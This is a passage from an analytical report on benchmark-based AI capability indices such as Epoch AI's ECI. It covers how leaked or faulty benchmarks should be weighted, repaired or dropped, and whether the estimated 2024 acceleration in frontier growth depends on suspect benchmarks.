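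Ratios remove the arbitrary units but not faults that change over time. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that benchmarks depend heavily on the models they are meant to measure. It suggests that a shared measurement artefact may explain why growth in both the ECI and METR's estimates of how long a task models can complete appeared to speed up in 2024, though it doesn't estimate the size of the effect. If two indices draw on similar tests, such an artefact could make them agree without either confirming the other. Leave-one-benchmark-out tests would reveal the artefact if it came from one or two benchmarks, but not if it were common to nearly all of them.

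## When is it better to drop, down-weight or repair a benchmark?

Repair is the best choice when the fault is a wrong answer key or a faulty test, provided someone knows the right answer and the index builder can rescore the older models. Dropping is better when leakage has inflated the scores by a large or growing amount and the index has enough other sound tests. Down-weighting suits cases in between, especially an old benchmark that links early models to recent ones. Builders rarely know how large the inflation is, so the choice depends heavily on what they assume about it.

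### Bias and variance

Dropping a suspect benchmark removes its error but also throws away information. Statisticians call these two problems bias and variance. Bias is how far an estimate is off on average, and variance is the estimate's average squared distance from its own mean. Mean squared error is the variance plus the squared bias.

Suppose the sound benchmarks give an estimate of a model's capability with variance v1, and a suspect benchmark gives an independent estimate with variance v2 and bias b. If the suspect one gets weight w and the sound one gets 1 − w, the combined estimate has a bias of wb and a variance of (1 − w)²v1 + w²v2. Its mean squared error is therefore:

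(1 − w)²v1 + w²(v2 + b²)

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the weight that makes this error smallest:

w = v1 / (v1 + v2 + b²)

The table uses variances of 4 for both estimates, which means a typical scatter of 2 ECI points.

| Bias b | Best weight on the suspect benchmark | Error at the best weight | Error at equal weights | Error after dropping it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
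| 2 | 0.33 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 0.17 | 3.3 | 6.0 | 4.0 |

The best weight for a suspect benchmark is never zero, so a builder who knew its bias b would always down-weight it rather than drop it. Dropping can make sense because b is unknown. At equal weights, keeping the benchmark gives the smaller error as long as b is below 2.8 points, the square root of v1 + v2. But the two estimates typically differ by 2.8 points even when neither is biased, so one model's results cannot be used to tell whether b is large enough to make dropping better.

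Dropping a doubtful benchmark loses little precision when many sound ones remain. If ten sound benchmarks each have a variance of 4 and independent errors, their average has a variance of 0.4, and adding an equally good eleventh would only reduce it to 0.36. The loss is larger for an older model with only four such scores, where dropping a sound one raises the variance from 1 to 1.33.

Errors on different benchmarks are probably correlated, because a developer that concentrates on one skill, such as programming, will beat its expected scores on several tests of that skill. If the two estimates' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best weight for the suspect benchmark at b = 2 falls from 0.33 to 0.25, because that benchmark adds less new information. If the "sound" benchmarks have the same bias as the suspect one, changing the weights cannot remove it.

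Extra variance also makes it harder to notice a change in the pace of progress. Ho and colleagues simulated a sudden acceleration and measured how long their method took to detect it. Raising the noise from 0.5 to 4 times its baseline level made detection take about four times as long on average. A builder who drops many benchmarks to be safe may end up with an unbiased index that is slow to reveal such changes.

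### Estimating the bias

Ordinary noise in benchmark results can hide a moderate bias. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that the same model scored from 74% to 80% on GPQA Diamond, depending on how testers configured the run. That range corresponds to 1.6 ECI points on a curve as steep as ARC-AGI's and 4.3 on one as shallow as WeirdML's. A leak that raised scores by the same amount would be hard to tell apart from a difference in settings.

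Ho and colleagues tried to measure inflation directly. They split benchmarks from 2024 or later by whether a leading developer had published at least one score on them, then estimated the same models' capabilities from each group. The estimates from benchmarks with developer-published scores were 0.12 raw units higher, which they equate to a sixth of a year of progress, or between 2 and 3 ECI points. With the variances in the table, equal weighting and dropping do about equally well at that level of inflation.

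The difference may also be due to chance. Random splits of the benchmarks produced a gap at least as large in 10% to 37% of trials, depending on which benchmark fixed the scale. The test also leaves out the old public benchmarks, where one would expect the most leakage, and it counts FrontierMath among the developers' targets even though most of its problems are secret. The test is therefore weak evidence that inflation is small on recent benchmarks and no evidence about inflation on GSM8K or MMLU.

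A builder who can't estimate b can use the average value of b² in the formula instead. If a benchmark is equally likely to have no bias or a bias of 4 points, the average of b² is 8 and the best weight is 0.25. Using the average bias of 2 points would give 0.33, which is too high. Uncertainty about a leak is therefore a reason to give the benchmark less weight.

A benchmark distorts an index's growth rate only through changes in its bias over time. If a benchmark with a weight of one third overstates the 2024 leader by 1 point and the 2026 leader by 4, it adds 1 point to the index's measured growth over the two years, or half a point a year.

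The best weight for a trend can therefore differ from the best weight for a ranking. In this example, the best weight for measuring growth is 0.32, with a variance of 8 in each estimate of the two-year gain and a bias of 3 points in the gain. The best weight for ranking the 2026 models is 0.17, with a bias of 4 points in the newest scores. A builder who publishes one index for both purposes has to compromise between the two weights.

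### Old benchmarks as bridges

Old public benchmarks have had the most time to leak, but they are also the main link between early and recent models. If a builder drops all of them, the index may be cleaner for recent models but unable to place those models on the same scale as GPT-4 or its predecessors.

In a hypothetical example, each bridging benchmark measures the gap between a group of old models and a group of new ones with a typical error of 3 points. Using four bridges with independent errors reduces the error to 1.5 points, and using two reduces it to 2.1. With no bridges, the two groups can't be compared. Testing the new models on more new benchmarks doesn't help, because the old models haven't been tested on them.

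The builder should therefore tolerate more leakage when there are fewer bridges. With the same numbers and equal weights, dropping one of four bridges is worthwhile once the leak inflates the new models' scores by more than 3.5 points. With two bridges, the threshold is 4.2 points. With one, the builder has to accept the bias or give up the comparison.

The oldest ECI data show how uncertain estimates can become when few results link the models. Epoch AI extended the index back to December 2021 but warned that the early data are highly uncertain and urged caution about values from before 2023. Ho and colleagues had left those years out of their main analysis because only a handful of models had scores. When they added about 100 early results, the estimated step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was about 0.6 raw units and the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 about 1, although many users remember the earlier step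 as more impressive. One explanation the paper offers is that the estimates for early models are especially unreliable.

Recent comparisons also suffer from a shortage of benchmarks that span enough model releases. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) identifies this shortage as the limiting factor in its analysis. Its WeirdML data, for instance, covered only about a year before reasoning models appeared, which left little statistical power to detect a change of pace.

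When there are too few shared scores, analysts have to fill the gap with assumptions. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* had scores for only 6% of the possible pairings of test-takers and benchmarks, and its four-skill version did not settle on one answer. The paper added the assumption that each new release in a model family tends to improve on the one before. This is reasonable for ranking models but risky for measuring progress, because part of the measured progress then comes from the assumption.

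One way to keep the link without trusting every score on an old benchmark is to include only the scores of models trained before a leak became likely. An IRT index allows this because it accepts missing results. Old and new models are then compared through a chain of benchmarks, each used only for the period before its likely leak. Errors accumulate along the chain, so three links with a typical error of 2 points each give a total error of about 3.5 points. The builder also has to choose a cut-off date for every benchmark.

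Another option is to run current models on the neglected tests, as *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* proposes for its group of old question-answering benchmarks. That would fill in the missing scores, but current models are the most likely to have had the answers in their training data, and many would score close to the maximum.

Running old models on new, secret tests avoids the leak. Anyone can still run an open-weight model such as Llama 2, while a commercial model may no longer be available. But old models score close to zero on most new tests. GPT-4 got 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, which gives only a rough estimate of its ability. The most useful bridge would be a new, secret set of easy questions, such as grade-school maths problems in the style of GSM8K, because old models could solve some of them. The strongest models would solve almost all of them, so the index would also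 need harder tests.

Builders who keep an old, nearly saturated benchmark also have to decide what value to give a perfect score. Epoch AI's statistical model cannot handle a score of exactly 100%, so Epoch AI counts it as 99.9%. Tim H (2026) objects in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that this choice affects the results.

The value used for a perfect score can change a capability estimate based on a single benchmark. With ARC-AGI's slope and noise of 10 points, a perfect score implies a capability about 21 points above the benchmark's difficulty if it is counted as 99.9%, and about 17 points above if it is counted as 99%. The effect on a published ECI should be much smaller for a model with many results, because its other scores also constrain the estimate.

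### Four ways to reduce a benchmark's influence

When a builder keeps a benchmark but reduces its influence, the choice of method matters because each method corrects for a different kind of error.

| Method | What the builder does | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-set weight | Fixes the benchmark's percentage of the average | The fault is equally serious for every model |
| Larger noise term | Lets scores scatter more widely around the expected curve | Errors go in both directions and differ from model to model |
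| Weighted likelihood | Counts each score as a fraction of a score | The scores are roughly right but deserve less say |
| Cap on a family's share | Limits the combined influence of related benchmarks | The builder can identify which benchmarks have faults in common |

Hand-set weights are the easiest to check, but a benchmark's percentage weight is a poor guide to how much it affects the ranking. In September 2026, GDP.pdf and Terminal-Bench 4.0 each had a weight of 10% in the Artificial Analysis index. According to Artificial Analysis, GPT-6 Astra scored 33.2% on GDP.pdf and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 28.2%, so that test added 0.5 points to Astra's lead over Sol, while Terminal-Bench added 1.9 points. A builder who halves the weight of a suspect benchmark should also look at the spread of its scores.

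A larger noise term suits faults that affect models at random, such as unstable test software or inconsistent settings. It suits leakage less well, because leaked answers only push scores upwards. Extra noise reduces the influence of an inflated score, but the index still treats that score as equally likely to be too high or too low.

When a builder fits an IRT index, every score contributes a term that reflects how probable the score is under the estimated capabilities, difficulties and slopes. In a weighted likelihood, the builder multiplies a suspect benchmark's terms by a factor between 0, which drops the benchmark, and 1, which keeps it in full. Epoch AI's methodology describes no such factor.

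For mid-range scores, giving a benchmark's likelihood a weight of 0.5 has about the same effect as multiplying its noise by 1.41, but the two methods differ near the ceiling. With ARC-AGI's slope, raising the noise from 10 to 14 points lowers the capability that a perfect score implies from about 21 to about 18.5 points above the benchmark's difficulty. Weighting the likelihood leaves that figure at 21 and only makes it count for less. A builder who adds noise may therefore unintentionally lower the capability estimates of the strongest models.

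A weighted likelihood can also weight individual scores differently, for example by giving half weight to scores from models released more than a year after the benchmark. This accounts for leakage growing over time, which a single weight per benchmark cannot do. A builder can also correct for duplication by multiplying the weight of each of two near-identical tests by 0.5.

Capping a benchmark family's share of the index limits the damage when several related tests have the same undiscovered fault, but families also differ in which models they favour. Epoch AI's *Alexander Barry*, a staff page summarising the researcher's publications, puts GPT-6 Astra first on the ECI in September 2026, with 166 points to Claude Fable 5.1's 164. Astra had 170 on maths benchmarks alone, and on software benchmarks it had 164 to Fable 5.1's 167. A cap on maths would therefore shrink Astra's overall lead, and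 a cap on software would widen it. The reason for a cap should be a suspected common fault or a published view of what the index ought to measure.

A cap is also hard to apply in an IRT index because a benchmark's influence differs from model to model. If a model has four scores and three are in maths, a 25% cap on maths would leave the other test with 75% of the influence on the model's estimate.

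### When repair is enough

Repair is the best option wherever it works, because it keeps both the benchmark's information and the link it provides between models tested on different benchmarks. If the only error is in the answer key, the builder can regrade stored responses, including those from models that have since been withdrawn. If the error is in the question, the hidden tests or the computing environment, the builder has to rerun the models on the corrected task. If nobody can establish the right answer, the builder has to remove the item, as Epoch AI did with a few FrontierMath problems.

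After repairing a benchmark, the builder has to rescore old models as well as new ones. Suppose the leading model scored 60% on the faulty version and would have scored 66% on the corrected one, where a newer model scores 80%. If the builder rescores only new models, the gain looks like 20 points when it is really 14. In an IRT index, the builder can avoid this error by entering the two versions as separate benchmarks, but the index then loses a link between old and new models unless enough models have taken both versions.

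When old models are no longer available, rescaling their existing scores can replace some repairs. For its WeirdML index, Epoch AI subtracted the score expected from guessing and divided by the range between that score and the highest achievable one. On a test where guessing earns 25% and label errors cap scores at 90%, a raw score of 70% becomes 69%, because (70 − 25) / (90 − 25) is 0.69. Like the ECI's rescaling for label errors, this method fails for models that have memorised faulty answers.

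Builders who have results for each question can repair a benchmark by removing only the bad questions. Epoch AI also built a maths index from individual questions in several benchmarks, and estimated a separate difficulty and slope for each question. Most of the ECI's sources report only overall scores, so the ECI works with whole benchmarks.

Auditors who check only the items that strong models fail, as OpenAI did on SWE-bench Verified, miss wrong answers that the grader accepted, so the corrected scores can be too high. Checking a random sample of passed items would catch some of these wrong answers.

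Correcting a leaked question doesn't undo the leak, because the question is still public and models that trained on it retain what they learned. Changing its numbers or wording makes it a new question, with a new difficulty and no results for older models. A correction can help detect leakage, however. If a model keeps giving the old wrong answer to an open-ended question, and models of similar ability rarely make that mistake, it was probably trained on the old key. This test works only for models trained before the corrected key is published, because the new key can leak too.

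### Held-out test sets

The obvious way to prevent leakage is to keep the questions secret, and Artificial Analysis has moved a growing share of its index to held-out material, reaching 40% by September 2026. The argument for secrecy is strong within limits, because builders do not have to guess at b while the questions stay secret.

Keeping a benchmark's questions secret protects only against leakage, and does so imperfectly when developers' servers receive the questions during testing. Scores on a held-out test can still saturate or rise through practice on the format, and errors in its answer key can persist because outsiders can't check it.

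Held-out tests also make an index dependent on whoever holds the questions. Artificial Analysis wrote AA-Briefcase, keeps its test set private, runs the models on it and publishes the ranking. An outsider can recalculate the index from the published scores, but can't check whether those scores are right. If the company stopped running the test, nobody else could continue the series, as they could with a public benchmark. Giving independent auditors confidential access would reduce this dependence, and so would releasing the questions once a test is retired.

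Private tests are also poor at linking scores across models unless many models have taken them. According to a profile of Epoch AI on Hugo Bowne's website, Anthropic adapted the ECI's software for internal use, with about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them Anthropic's own. Too few results connect the internal tests to the public ones, so Anthropic's scores are not comparable with Epoch AI's.

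A held-out set is most useful when paired with a public set of the same kind. If a builder writes one pool of questions, publishes a random half and keeps the other half secret, the two halves start out equally difficult. Any later gap between a model's scores on the two halves estimates the inflation on the public half. That estimate would supply the missing b in the formula.

This comparison takes a lot of questions. With 200 questions in each half and a model that solves about 50% of them, chance alone produces a typical gap of 5 percentage points. The builder would need about 800 questions in each half to detect an inflation of 5 points with reasonable confidence. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, and Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89.

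## Do estimated frontier growth rates change when suspect benchmarks are removed?

Epoch AI and the researchers who designed its index have tested the growth estimate in many ways, but not by removing the benchmarks with known faults and remeasuring the acceleration. Their results and published data still partly answer the question. Since 2024 the frontier has risen by about 14 to 16 index points a year in every version of the calculation. The growth rate before 2024 is much less certain, and the claim that the pace of progress nearly doubled depends on it.

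### The acceleration estimate

The claim comes from Epoch AI's analysis of the ECI frontier from December 2021 to December 2025. To reach back that far, Epoch relaxed its entry rules to admit models from before 2023 with as few as three benchmark scores. The resulting sample had 149 models, 17 of which set a record when they came out. Epoch then fitted two straight lines that meet at a break, tried 5,000 dates for the break, and chose the one with the smallest squared errors.

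The best date for a change in growth rate was 8 April 2024. The frontier rose by 8.3 points a year before then and by 15.5 points a year afterwards, 1.85 times as fast.

Epoch AI estimated the uncertainty by resampling its data with replacement and refitting the lines each time. In the middle 90% of samples, the earlier rate was 6 to 11 points a year, the later rate was 13 to 18, and the ratio of later to earlier was 1.3 to 3.1. The break fell between March 2023 and August 2024. OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, after that whole range, so the usual explanation for the acceleration fits the dates only loosely.

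Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the analysis also compared them on two criteria that penalise extra parameters, AIC and the stricter BIC. Two lines scored better on AIC in 90% of 2,000 resampled data sets and on BIC in about 80%. Epoch AI did not test a smooth exponential curve, which might describe the same points without a break.

Epoch AI's later figure, 14 points a year since September 2024, is slightly lower. That line begins with o1-mini and so leaves out the nine points the frontier gained between April and September 2024, which means the lower figure is not a sign of a slowdown.

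In November 2026 the ECI moved to a Bayesian model that gives nearly saturated benchmarks more influence than before. The estimated growth trend may therefore differ under the new model, but Epoch AI's one-line summary of the change does not include a new growth rate.

### How much depends on a few early models

The scores behind both estimates are public, so anyone can fit the same two lines to a different set of records. The table shows such fits with the break fixed at 8 April 2024. The first row reproduces the published result.

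| Records included | Points a year before the break | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 17 records, December 2021 to November 2025 | 8.3 | 15.5 | 1.9 |
| Only the 13 records from GPT-4 (March 2023) on | 2.7 | 16.2 | 6.1 |
| The same 13, plus LLaMA-65B (February 2023) | 10.6 | 16.0 | 1.5 |
| Later edition of the scores, GPT-4 to November 2025 | 1.9 | 16.3 | 8.4 |
| Later edition, GPT-4 to June 2026 | 2.1 | 16.0 | 7.6 |

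Growth accelerates in every row, but the size of the acceleration varies, mostly because the rate before the break ranges from 1.9 to 10.6 while the rate after it stays between 15.5 and 16.3. Epoch AI says its conclusions do not change substantially when models from before 2023 are excluded.

The early frontier rose quickly and then nearly stalled. It climbed from 104 to 119 points in the 97 days between DeepMind's Gopher and GPT-3.5, and GPT-4 added another seven points a year later. Over the next thirteen months, until GPT-4 Turbo, it rose by only 1.5 points. A single line through this history gives about 8 points a year, but the frontier never rose at that rate for long.

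Including one model, Meta's LLaMA-65B, changes the ratio from 6.1 to 1.5. LLaMA-65B scored 109 points, fewer than GPT-3.5 had a year earlier, so it did not set a real record. But it came out 18 days before GPT-4, so it counts as the first record in a data set that begins in January 2023.

Even without such accidents, the earlier rate depends on GPT-4's score. In the later edition, Epoch AI gives GPT-4 126.2 points, with a 90% interval from 120.8 to 130.1. The frontier would have risen by 6.4 points a year between GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo if the true score were at the bottom of that interval, and would not have risen if it were at the top.

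Old public tests such as GSM8K and MMLU largely determine the estimated capability of GPT-4 and its predecessors. Removing them would therefore change the estimated growth rate before 2024 more than the rate after it, however they affected recent models' scores. As a result, a leaked old benchmark could shift the ratio between the two rates in a direction that is hard to predict from the leak alone.

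Correcting the data also changes the ratio. The original estimate used a single entry for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, dated May 2024, with 132.3 points. The later edition of the scores splits it into a May version with 127.2 points and a September version with 132.7. The record that the original analysis dated to six weeks after the break was therefore probably set in the autumn. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet takes that place on the frontier, with 130 points in June 2024, the ratio rises from 1.85 to about 2.0. Correcting this one date makes only a small difference, but it implies a larger acceleration.

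### Four metrics and eight curves

In April 2026 Epoch AI tested four measures of progress for acceleration: the ECI, METR's time horizon (the length of task that a model completes half the time), a maths index and an index built from WeirdML alone.

It prepared the data for each measure in four ways. One version includes only models that set a record. Another includes the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record. The other two give every day a score, either by carrying the last record forward or by drawing a straight line from one record to the next. The straight line keeps a burst of small releases from looking like faster progress.

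It then fitted eight curves to each data set:

- a single straight line
- separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models
- a line that may have one break
- five curves that bend upwards, from a gentle logarithmic one to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date

To compare the curves, it fitted each one to the data up to a certain date, measured how well the curve predicted the next six months, then moved the date forward by one observation and repeated the process. A flexible curve does not score better on this test by fitting noise in the earlier data.

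On three of the four measures, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several upward-bending curves did nearly as well on each measure, so Epoch AI concludes that it cannot determine a precise growth rate. All four ways of preparing the data led to the same broad conclusions.

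The report also includes a leave-one-out test, but it keeps every benchmark. Each trial drops one model, or a block of 10% of the days, and checks whether a different curve now predicts best. A curve joins the "best-performing" set if it beats the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials. If leaked answers had raised the scores of all recent models, the trend would look much the same whichever model the analyst left out.

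The maths index comes closer to a test of benchmark quality because it shows the acceleration on a different, smaller set of tests. It combines MATH Level 5, OTIS Mock AIME and both parts of FrontierMath with MathArena, a separate collection of maths results. But the report came out two months before the corrected version of FrontierMath, so the index included problems with wrong answers.

Wrong answer keys probably did little harm to the maths index, which uses results on individual questions. Almost every model fails a question with a wrong key, so the fit gives it a very high difficulty and it has little effect on any model's estimated ability. The ECI uses results on whole benchmarks, so it cannot discount individual bad questions. If the MATH problems had leaked to recent models, the fit for either index would treat those models' answers as evidence of ability.

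### Why WeirdML did not accelerate

The WeirdML index was the exception, as a single straight line predicted its data best. Epoch AI offers two explanations. One is that developers have not directed much reinforcement learning (training by rewarding successful attempts) at tasks like WeirdML's, which give a model five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. The other is that there is little data from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect.

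The first explanation bears on the reliability of the other measures. Epoch AI points out that the three measures that accelerated are concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers have targeted both fields, and a computer can check the answers automatically, so they suit reinforcement learning well. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks without those properties.

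The contrast has two possible explanations. Models may have improved faster at maths and programming in general, and WeirdML's unusual format happens to miss it. Or developers may have trained for the kind of test that makes up the index, and WeirdML shows progress without such training. Ho and colleagues found no WeirdML score published by a leading developer, which fits the second explanation. But WeirdML is only one benchmark, with a short series of results. Its prediction test could only begin in January 2025, after the first reasoning models, whereas the test on the ECI began in June 2024.

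Removing faulty benchmarks would not show which of the two readings is correct. Training for a benchmark's format does not introduce wrong answers or leaked questions, so a benchmark that developers had trained for heavily could still pass an audit.

### Dropping benchmarks at random

The closest thing to a removal test is in the paper behind the index, where Ho and colleagues refitted the index 100 times, each time dropping a random share of the benchmarks. The median growth rate was 0.54 raw units a year, compared with 0.55 when every benchmark was included. In 95% of the draws the growth rate was between 0.43 and 0.64, so dropping benchmarks at random usually changed the estimate by no more than about a fifth in either direction.

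This result suggests that the index does not depend heavily on any particular test. It is weaker evidence about the effect of faulty benchmarks, because a random draw removes sound and suspect benchmarks at roughly the same rate. If half the benchmarks had leaked, about half of those remaining in each draw would have leaked too.

The test also measures one growth rate for the whole period, not the ratio of the rates before and after the break. The choice of benchmarks could shift growth from one side of 2024 to the other without changing the average. The size of a raw unit depends on the fit, because the paper defines the unit through a single benchmark, WinoGrande. Some of the spread between 0.43 and 0.64 may therefore come from changes in the unit.

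The paper reports several other checks.

| What Ho and colleagues changed | What happened |
|---|---|
| Added about 100 results from before 2023 | Growth fell from 0.55 to 0.42 units a year, and the acceleration from 1.95 times to about 1.7 times |
| Required fewer benchmarks per model | Similar estimates overall, with more outliers |
| Set the scale with a different benchmark | Very small changes in estimated capabilities |
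| Replaced the S-shaped curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% | Both versions predicted scores about equally well |

None of these rows involves a suspect benchmark, but the first, like the refits above, shows that the early data affect the ratio more than anything else an analyst can change.

Noise alone might also produce a ratio of this size. Ho and colleagues ran their detection method on artificial data in which progress never sped up. It falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of trials on average, and in 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. On the real data, the ratio was 1.95, just under their detection threshold of 2. They recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further study.

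Another of their checks does single out a suspect benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. When they used the index to predict METR's time horizons, it explained 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. Predictions from SWE-bench Verified scores were less accurate than guessing the average time horizon every time, which is surprising because METR's suite consists largely of software tasks. The same was true of LiveBench, a general test with regularly updated questions. The comparisons covered few models, so chance could explain the result, as could differences in testing set-up, but it is a reason to put SWE-bench Verified first on a list of benchmarks to remove. The paper does not report the index's growth rate without SWE-bench Verified.

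### Rebuilt versions of the index

Outside researchers have rebuilt the ECI with four skills instead of one. They also built a single-scale version for comparison, and left out eight benchmarks that people find easy and AI models find hard, including ARC-AGI. Their results don't isolate the effect of removing those benchmarks, because the team also added other benchmarks, included human test-takers and scored each setting of a model separately. Any of these changes could contribute to a gap between their results and Epoch AI's.

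The four-skill version extrapolates its trends from the last 18 months of records, a period too short to include the 2024 break. Over that period it shows no slowdown in abstract reasoning, science or long multi-step tasks, and possibly an acceleration in the last. The finding of steady growth partly results from the method's assumption that new releases tend to improve.

Anthropic's internal version of the index could provide a more useful check, because its mostly in-house benchmarks are less likely to have leaked through public websites. Its scores are not comparable with the public ECI's, but ratios of growth rates are, because they have no units. If growth on these mostly private tests also nearly doubled in 2024, leakage would be a poor explanation for the public result. The check would still be imperfect, because Anthropic also trains some of the models and knows what its tests reward.

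### How bad the suspect benchmarks would have to be

A rough calculation can indicate whether a few faulty benchmarks could have produced the acceleration. If the sound benchmarks kept improving at the old rate after April 2024, the faulty ones would have to account for all the extra growth. Assuming the index is roughly a weighted average, the growth they would need depends on their share of the total influence on the leading models' scores.

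| Share of influence held by faulty benchmarks | Required growth, compared with sound benchmarks, for a ratio of 1.85 | For a ratio of 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.5 times as fast | 4 times as fast |
| 25% | 4.4 times | 2.2 times |
| 50% | 2.7 times | 1.6 times |
| 75% | 2.1 times | 1.4 times |

To explain the whole acceleration, one leaked benchmark with a tenth of the influence would need to improve almost ten times as fast as the rest. Its scores would soon reach the ceiling, where it loses influence. A few bad tests are therefore unlikely to explain all of the acceleration, though they could explain part of it. But if the true ratio is near the bottom of the published range, a quarter of the benchmarks would only have to improve about twice as fast as the others.

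The inflation of 0.12 raw units that Ho and colleagues estimated for benchmarks with developer-published scores leads to a similar conclusion. Between the break and GPT-5's release 16 months later, the frontier gained about 0.92 units, compared with 0.47 at the old rate. If the entire 0.12 built up after the break and the index absorbed all of it, removing it would lower growth since the break from 0.69 to 0.60 units a year, and the ratio to the old rate from 1.95 to 1.7. Inflation may be higher for the newest models than for the average one.

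FrontierMath provides some further evidence because most of its problems were unpublished. Its best score in the early edition of the ECI rose from 1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 27% for GPT-5. Leaked answers on public websites cannot explain that rise, and the wrong reference answers to many problems would have made it smaller.

A fault that nearly all the benchmarks share is much harder to rule out. In the last row of the table, scores on the affected tests would need to rise only about twice as fast as scores on the others. Auditing benchmarks one at a time would not find such a fault if it came from how people choose and write new tests.

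### Benchmarks written around the newest models

Critics of capability indices have argued that the choice of benchmarks can make progress appear to speed up, and that this has happened. People write benchmarks to separate current models and the ones they expect soon. Around 2024 they produced many new tests of maths, programming and long chains of reasoning, which reasoning models do best. An index that adds these tests shifts towards the strengths of the newest models, and may record a jump even if general ability has grown steadily. Economists would call such an index endogenous, because the models it measures have influenced which tests it includes.

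Giving each benchmark its own difficulty and slope guards against part of the problem. But the index still assumes that scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve, shifted and stretched, which may not be true of both chess puzzles and software repair. Ho and colleagues found that a cut-off straight line predicts scores about as well as the S-curve, so the data provide little evidence about the exact shape.

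A more specific concern is that the fit may misestimate the benchmarks' slopes. One critic calculated that benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, and about twice as steep without regularisation, a penalty that keeps a fit's estimates from becoming extreme. Ho and colleagues use such a penalty. If it makes the slopes more alike than they really are, the fit underestimates the slopes of the newer tests. A larger gain in capability is then required to explain the same gain in score, so recent progress looks too fast. Progress on older tests looks too slow, because the fit overestimates their slopes.

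In the extreme case, where the unpenalised slopes are correct and each period relies only on its own tests, this would inflate the ratio by a factor of 2 / 1.5, or 1.33. A true acceleration of about 1.4 would then appear as 1.85. The real effect is probably smaller, because models scored on both old and new tests limit how far the two scales can drift apart. The Bayesian version of the ECI also starts by assuming that slopes are broadly similar, so it may have the same bias for benchmarks with few scores.

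Critics extend the argument to METR's time horizon, which also began growing faster in 2024. METR's suite combines a set of very short software tasks with a set of longer ones, and growth appears to speed up at about the point where models finish the short tasks and start on the long ones. Joining different sets of tasks could therefore produce a similar apparent acceleration in both measures. WeirdML, a single test, shows no acceleration, which fits the critics' explanation and the one based on reinforcement learning equally well.

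#### Using only benchmarks older than the model

The debate has produced two proposals for testing the idea. One is to refit the index using only scores where the benchmark is older than the model, because nobody could have designed a 2021 test around a 2025 model.

Of the 38 benchmarks that Ho and colleagues list, 16 came out before GPT-4, 19 before Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and all 38 before GPT-5. The rule would therefore leave GPT-5's scores unchanged but remove GPT-4's results on benchmarks published after March 2023. GPT-4 would keep its scores on tests such as HellaSwag, MMLU and GSM8K, where it was already close to the ceiling, and lose its 1% on OTIS Mock AIME. This would make its position less certain, and the estimated growth rate before 2024 depends on that position.

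The rule also conflicts with the standard protection against leaked answers, which is to use benchmarks published after the model's training ended. An analyst who also wants to avoid tests designed around the model needs benchmarks published before the model existed, and a public benchmark can hardly ever meet both conditions.

| | Benchmark older than the model | Benchmark newer than the model's training data |
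|---|---|---|
| Could its answers be in the training data? | Yes, if it is public | No |
| Could its makers have designed it around the model? | No | Yes, if the model was already out |

A benchmark can meet both conditions if it is published in the months between the end of a model's data collection and the model's release. Prathifkumar and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's training data ends in November 2024, and Anthropic released the model on 24 February 2025. Seven of the 38 benchmarks came out between the start of December and the release. That might be enough to place one model roughly on the index, but few models would have the same seven, and the index needs shared benchmarks to link models. Some of the questions may also be older than the benchmarks that contain them.

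Secret benchmarks can meet both conditions for much longer because they do not become exposed just by getting older. FrontierMath qualifies for models released after February 2025. But the acceleration dates from 2024, so testing it would require secret benchmarks from 2023 or earlier that developers had never seen and that someone had run on models from before and after the acceleration.

The proposal is therefore useful mainly as a check on the critics' theory. If the acceleration disappeared under the rule, there would be reason to doubt that it was real. Leaked answers on old tests could explain the acceleration if it remained. The critic who raised the problem expects it to shrink only slightly and would not count its survival as confirmation.

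#### Letting slopes differ by which came first

The other proposal keeps every score but gives each benchmark two slopes, one for AI models released before it and one for those released after. A simpler version uses a single factor for the whole index, which multiplies a benchmark's slope whenever the AI model is older than the benchmark. If test-makers tune benchmarks to the models around them, the factor should differ from 1, and the adjusted growth rate would show how much the tuning matters.

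This would need far less data than the first proposal, and it would keep GPT-4's results on newer tests. But it cannot separate tuning from leakage, because leaked answers also affect only the models that come after a benchmark and can raise its apparent slope among those models. A factor of 0.8, for example, would show that benchmarks behave differently before and after their release without showing the cause.

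Letting the difficulty change as well would account for a leak that helped all later models equally. But it would effectively split each benchmark into two unrelated tests, one for older models and one for newer ones, so no benchmark would link the two groups and the index could not compare them.

The rule would work better combined with evidence from outside the index. Comparing scores on the secret and public halves of a benchmark could show how much of the change came from leakage, and the remainder would be a better estimate of tuning.

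### A refit that would answer the question

The most direct test is to remove the suspect benchmarks, recompute the index, and check whether the ratio of growth after the break to growth before it changes. Ho and colleagues have released their code, and a fit takes several seconds at most. The scores are in the public data archive that Epoch AI used for its April 2026 report, and Epoch AI has described each step of the method for finding the break. The code uses the older least-squares method, so its results would need checking against the Bayesian version.

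An analyst who tried enough subsets of benchmarks could get almost any ratio, so the analyst needs to choose the subsets and justify each one before calculating ratios. The evidence on individual benchmarks suggests three subsets.

| Set to remove | Reason for suspicion | Likely effect on the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and the first version of FrontierMath | Audits found faulty tests or wrong answers | Up, because the faults lower the scores of strong models most |
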